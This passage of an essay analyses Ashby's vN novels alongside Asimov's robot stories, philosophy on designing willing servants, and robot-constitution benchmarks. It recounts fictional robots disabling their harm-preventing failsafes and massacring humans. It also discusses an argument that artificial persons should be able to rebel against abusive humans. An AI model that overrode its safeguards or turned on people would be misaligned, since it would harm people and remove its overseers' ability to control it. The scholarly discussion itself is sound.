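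A more careful manufacturer might remove the penalty and leave only the desire to please. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, argue that this would still be wrong if the servant had the moral status of a person. They borrow an example from Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, in which a talking cow wants to be eaten and cheerfully recommends cuts of its own body to diners. They object that the cow values its life less than a diner's meal, and they blame its designers for giving it so little self-respect. They would require that a being with a person's moral status appreciate its own worth and have time and opportunity to examine its values and perhaps reject them.

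They also describe two conscious space probes that joyfully plunge into the Sun to collect data. One comes into existence already wanting to do this. The other grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways of living and eventually chooses the mission. By then the two may be identical apart from their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think that only the second has had a proper chance to make the choice its own. For the same reason, they doubt that the cow can really consent.

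Petersen had argued against this kind of distinction. If evolution one day produced humans who loved to help others, we would presumably call them free, and he finds it odd to deny the same freedom to an exact copy from the Person-o-Matic. But history does seem to matter to consent. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, cites a philosopher's example of a dean who hypnotises an easy-going student into becoming as industrious as her classmate. The two now have similar minds, but only the classmate developed hers freely. Petersen would answer that the dean overrode desires the student already had, while a newly made servant has none to override. That difference is real, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

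Bales makes another comparison that is closer to Javier's situation. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife so devoted to her husband that she wears what he likes, invites the guests he wants and sleeps with him whenever he is in the mood. Nobody forces her. Bales argues that she is hardly governing her own life if she always has to find out what her husband wants before she knows what she wants. A robot designed only to serve would be worse off, he argues, because the wife at least has some wishes of her own. Chomanski, in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), also rejects creating obedient servants with human-level intelligence, and argues that making them is wrong partly because it is manipulative.

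In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons* (2025), Schwitzgebel asks what the servant would do if people treated it badly, regardless of its history. He describes a man who has happily cleaned a university cafeteria since the 1980s. The man isn't servile, because he does the job for his own reasons and would leave if conditions became bad enough. Schwitzgebel thinks artificial persons should be able to do the same, and to rebel if necessary: "They should not be so safe that we can abuse them with impunity." He admits that someone who cares only about total happiness will probably disagree. But even that person has little reason to approve of the failsafe, which leaves Javier in one miserable relationship after another.

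All these arguments assume that the servant can matter morally for its own sake. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that a being needs consciousness, or at least the potential for it, to have the moral status of a person. If the vN had no experiences, the man in the restaurant would not be wronging his "daughters", though other people might still fear what he would do to human children. Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) recommends treating robots as property, and Petersen places Bryson among those who think that we could no more wrong a robot servant than a washing machine. When a machine's moral status is uncertain, Schwitzgebel and Garza advise against making it, because people would risk either enslaving a person or sacrificing human interests for an object.

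Readers know that Ashby's robots are self-aware, because she told PSTD that they always have been and *iD* follows Javier's thoughts. Her human characters can judge only by the robots' behaviour, which New Eden designed to please humans.

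## How the failsafe breaks and what follows

The vN have the same trouble with humans, whom New Eden expected them to recognise by detecting affect. Derek, the engineer who had spent the afternoon warning the archbishops about that decision, is one of its casualties.

### Derek and Susie

Derek's parents, friends and lovers all think that he doesn't feel things the way other people do. In the prologue of *iD*, which StoryBundle reprints, he comes home from the meeting and politely turns down Susie's offer of sex. She mentions that the people she lived with before him were angry to find out she wasn't new. Derek is angry too, but when she asks, he tells her he isn't. Then she takes him to the attic, where the older prototypes sit naked around a ping-pong table playing hearts, and he asks in an unusually high voice why he should be frightened.

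Susie concludes that Derek is an android and that New Eden is using him to test her failsafe. She tells him that he was supposed to want sex, lose his temper and get scared, and that he has done none of these things. Derek protests that even a total psychopath would still be a human being, which is true but gives her no way to test whether he is one. She admits that she isn't completely certain, takes a screwdriver from a roof beam and stabs him to find out. His blood and tears show her that he is human. She breaks down, and Derek expects to die.

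Susie reasons fairly well from what she knows. New Eden does test her, and Derek does report on her. She goes wrong because he hides what he feels, the sort of performance he had described to the archbishops a few hours earlier. What she does with her remaining doubt is harder to excuse. A robot that weighed even a small chance of killing a man against the value of finding out would have put the screwdriver down. The failsafe doesn't make a vN weigh that risk, because it reacts only to suffering that the vN already believes to be human.

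Asimov wrote about both humans and robots trying to judge who is human. In "Evidence" (1946), a politician's opponents suspect him of being a robot. As Clarke explains, they can't prove it from his behaviour, because the Three Laws would make a robot act much like a good human being. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria have vanished, and the robots they left behind attack visitors. The First Law should prevent this, but these robots count people as human only if they speak with a Solarian accent. Gladia, who grew up on Solaria and left long ago, can still get them to accept her by speaking with her childhood accent. Clarke quotes the novel's conclusion that the laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be".

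On Solaria, somebody chose to define humans in a way that leaves out foreigners, and the robots apply that definition correctly. New Eden meant to include everyone. Its archbishops kept telling Derek that humanity, like pornography, was something you knew when you saw it. They left him out without noticing, although he was sitting in front of them and one of them had just cited his trouble with emotions as a reason to doubt his report. The robots in Asimov's novel settle on a better definition, which covers every member of the species *Homo sapiens*. That definition would correct the Solarians' exclusion of foreigners, but it would not have helped Susie, who needed a way to tell which species whoever was in her attic belonged to.

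### The nurses' exception

In the prologue of *vN*, also on StoryBundle, Portia lunges for Amy at the graduation, and Nate, a five-year-old with a crush on Amy, trips her. Portia grabs him by the ankle and throws him into the audience. She knows he is human, and killing him has no effect on her.

Portia belongs to the nursing clade, whose failsafe was deliberately weakened. According to Murphy, humans did this because of a disaster, so that nurses could perform procedures such as amputations, and the nurses remained after the disaster ended. Over the years Portia took in other companies' modifications, rewrote some of her own code and exploited security holes, until the First Law was only "a nagging voice". She still hears the prohibition, but it no longer makes her ill, which was the only way the failsafe could stop her.

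Asimov had told a similar story in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Physicists at a research station in space work in gamma radiation that is harmless to them in short exposures but can destroy a robot's brain. The station's robots keep rushing in to rescue them, which either delays the work or ruins the robots. Ordering them to stay out doesn't help, because the First Law outranks the Second. So the station secretly acquires a few robots without the First Law's inaction clause, meaning they still may not harm a human but need not prevent harm. When an exasperated physicist swears at one of them, Nestor 10, and tells him to get lost, the robot hides among sixty-two ordinary robots that look identical to him. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist, has to find him.

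Calvin explains that without the missing clause, a robot like Nestor 10 could drop a heavy weight above a man and mean no harm, because the robot would know it was quick enough to catch the weight. Once it had let go, nothing would oblige it to catch it. Nestor 10 never tries this, but when Calvin exposes him he moves to attack her, and what is left of his First Law barely holds him back.

Asimov's engineers could remove one clause of the First Law and keep the other. The failsafe can't be divided this way, because the same reaction stops a vN from causing pain and from ignoring it. Anyone who weakens that reaction so a vN can work in an operating theatre also weakens it everywhere else.

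Portia can also pass the fault on. Nicoll, in *Runaway Robot*, a review of *vN*, points out that iterations share their parent's design and essential programming, so a peculiarity in one member of a clade may turn up in all of them, though it may not be easy to spot. If Nicoll is right that all of Portia's descendants must have faulty failsafes, Charlotte was probably acting at Lake Temescal when she stared at the sand as if to avoid seeing the boy's cut hand. Jack had been with her for seven years and was completely taken in. Nestor 10 hides in the same way, leaping to save the man in Calvin's staged accident along with all the robots who have no choice.

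### Hammerberg

In *ReV* the failsafe begins to disappear from vN of other clades. Accounts differ on who is responsible. The blurb on Madeline Ashby's web page *The Machine Dynasty Omnibus* credits Portia, while Salon Futura and garik16's 2020 review in *SciFi/Fantasy Book Review* credit Amy. Library Journal's 2020 review of *ReV* mentions only contaminated food. These accounts are probably compatible. Amy has found a way to disable the failsafe and is distributing it, apparently in food, and Portia takes some of the supply. In a scene that Ashby posted online, Portia, who now exists only in computer networks, watches an airline clerk called Carla deal with a rude passenger. She decides to send Carla a fruit basket containing some of "Amy's tempting little apples" so that Carla can punch the next rude passenger through the chest.

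Some of the first vN to go free work at Hammerberg, a horror theme park. Salon Futura describes its customers as young women who come for sex with vN playing vampires and werewolves. Visitors can also stake the vampires, cut off their heads or burn village women as witches. These attacks kill the vN, so the park needs them to iterate quickly. Once their failsafes stop working, they massacre the guests.

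Humans then hunt the freed vN harder than before, and governments turn to the imprisoned LeMarque for his secret plan to dispose of his creations. A reader writing in Spanish in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* points out that Portia can get into any network but can't read a document that nobody has digitised. Amy, who lives with her family in the vN city of Mecha, is secretly preparing to take all the vN to Mars. The same reader finds her plan very naive and complains that Ashby ignores the technical difficulties so thoroughly that the plan might as well be a magic spell.

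Portia narrates nearly all of this, and she casually kills people who annoy her. According to garik16, she says in the second chapter that this is the true story of "how I destroyed humanity. And saved the world." Readers have reason to doubt both claims, since Ashby told PSTD that she thinks of Portia as "controlling, vicious, needy, delusional".

Asimov began writing about robots partly to get away from this plot. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity, and Hammerberg is a small-scale version of this. In one of Asimov's own later stories, "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), robots come close to such a rebellion even though no one has removed the laws. Two of them decide that they should obey the humans who are fittest in mind, character and knowledge, agree that bodily shape is irrelevant, and recognise each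 other as the fittest humans available.

### Panic and revenge

Berlin, reviewing the first novel, found it hard to believe that the world would take Portia's crime so calmly. As far as the public can tell, any robot might suddenly turn dangerous. Yet Berlin saw no panic or round-up of robots, and Amy passes as another robot of her model by using a false name.

Berlin overlooks the round-up of the Portia models. In the excerpt from *vN* that Ashby published in 2012, humans are taking them all to Redmond, and Nicoll describes a nationwide hunt for the whole clade. Confining the hunt to one clade is reasonable if the fault passes from mother to daughter. But the rest of Berlin's objection is sound. The prologue mentions millions of angry people who have lost their jobs to vN, and they would surely have used a child's murder against them. It is also hard to see how a restaurant came to employ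 a waitress with the most wanted face in the country.

By *ReV* humans have panicked, and Salon Futura's reviewer finds it "hard to escape the conviction that Portia is right". Portia wants to kill all the humans before it is too late, and governments are looking for a way to get rid of the vN. But they are looking because of Hammerberg, and each person she kills gives them another reason to use whatever they find. Each side can claim that the other left it no choice, though Portia had killed Nate long before this crisis began. She may well be right about what humans intend, but that doesn't justify killing all of them, including those who have never met a vN.

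The vN at Hammerberg may have killed because they had lost the failsafe, or because of what people had done to them while they had it. Losing the failsafe isn't enough to make a vN violent. Amy has never had a working one. Jack and Charlotte brought her up lovingly, though they kept her hungry, and she responds to human cruelty by leaving the planet. Charlotte, who was probably free as well, lived peacefully with Jack. Javier has suffered years of abuse without hurting anyone, but his failsafe prevents it. The vN at Hammerberg have been abused and are also free of the failsafe. Portia is harder to place. Berlin thinks she is avenging the abuse of the vN, but that hardly explains why she tells Charlotte that Amy "can be replaced". Ashby invented all these characters, though, and another novelist could have made the vampires less violent.

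The failsafe had hidden the danger. If visitors had treated human staff like this, the staff would have complained, walked out or hit somebody, giving the owners some warning. Library Journal describes the vN as dutifully complying until the food reaches them.

In "Little Lost Robot", Calvin makes the related point that all normal life resents domination, especially by an inferior, and that robots are physically and to some extent mentally superior to people. She says only the First Law keeps them slavish. Without it, she thinks, the first order anyone gave a robot would end in that person's death. So Asimov had already seen that the law might be holding down a resentment that obedience itself had caused. He limits the idea to one conversation before returning to the search for Nestor 10, whereas Ashby develops it through a theme park setting.

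### Rules for makers, and longer rules for robots

In 2009, three years before *vN* came out, Murphy and Woods had objected that real robots couldn't reliably recognise humans. They also thought that the First Law put responsibility for safety on the wrong party, since a robot is a product and its makers and owners have to answer for it. Woods complained in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that "our cultural view of robots has always been anti-people, pro-robot". The two proposed laws of their own, which in paraphrase are:

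1. Humans may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and keeps to the other two laws.

Under Murphy and Woods's first law, the archbishops could not have responded to Derek's report with another meeting and a prayer. Under their second, a robot need not obey everyone. It could ignore a hacker, or politely ask a superior to confirm an order that exceeded the speaker's authority. But Murphy and Woods were writing about machines that nobody thought could suffer. Hammerberg might have passed a safety inspection every year until the massacre, since its guests always went home unhurt. Inspectors would have closed the park for failing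 to meet the first law's high ethical standards only if they had believed that the vN mattered too.

Another approach keeps written rules but makes them much more detailed. In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build in Asimov's laws because the laws were in English, and "how the heck do you program that?" Language models can now take rules written in English directly. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tested how well this works. They started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. An AI model proposed a hazard, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator drew it in. The first model then wrote instructions that a robot might receive in that scene. Other questions came from hospital injury reports. The model under test had to decide whether an instruction was undesirable, and the researchers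 measured how often it agreed with human voters. Their evaluation set contains 2,273 actions and instructions, with human labels for 1,140.

Sermanet and colleagues then added a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language, to the start of the model's prompt. Asimov wrote abstract laws by hand, but the researchers had a model derive specific rules from the dangerous scenes. The best result with these generated constitutions was 84.3% agreement, higher than with human-written constitutions or none at all. Automatically amending the rules raised one constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%. Very short constitutions rely more on the model already being well-intentioned, and a long, prescriptive one worked better when the underlying model was hostile. The researchers also value written rules because people can read them and adapt them to local laws and customs, which LeMarque allowed nobody to do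 with the failsafe.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, took their questions from 824 works about robots and AI, most of them fiction. They used a language model to recall moments when a machine had to make a decision and to invent alternatives to what it did. People labelled 264 of the possible answers. The fictional machines had acted as people wanted only 21.2% of the time. A current model's answers matched the human labels 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with one. With a constitution, they still matched about 92% of the time when the prompt was written to mislead the model. The paper gives two different figures, 23.3% and 51.3%, for misleading prompts without a constitution.

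These tests assess judgement only on paper, and *SciFi-Benchmark* scores a model only where the human voters reached a consensus, which removes the cases people argue about. One of its rules, which a model generated from *R.U.R.*, forbids starting violence towards humans "unless in immediate self-defense". The researchers mention it as an example of science fiction's bias towards conflict, which their amending process is meant to correct. A vN playing a witch at Hammerberg might want to keep the exception, because it would permit resistance to being burned.

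Neither paper addresses what the robot is owed. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) comes closer. Chakraborty rejects obedience as the basis for coexistence with AI and proposes a relationship that benefits both sides, under institutions that can reverse it if it goes wrong. In Chakraborty's simulations, the relationship remains stable with very little domination. Too little governance can let one side dominate, and too much can stifle the machines' development. These results depend on the equations Chakraborty chose, much as the massacre at Hammerberg depends on Ashby's plot.
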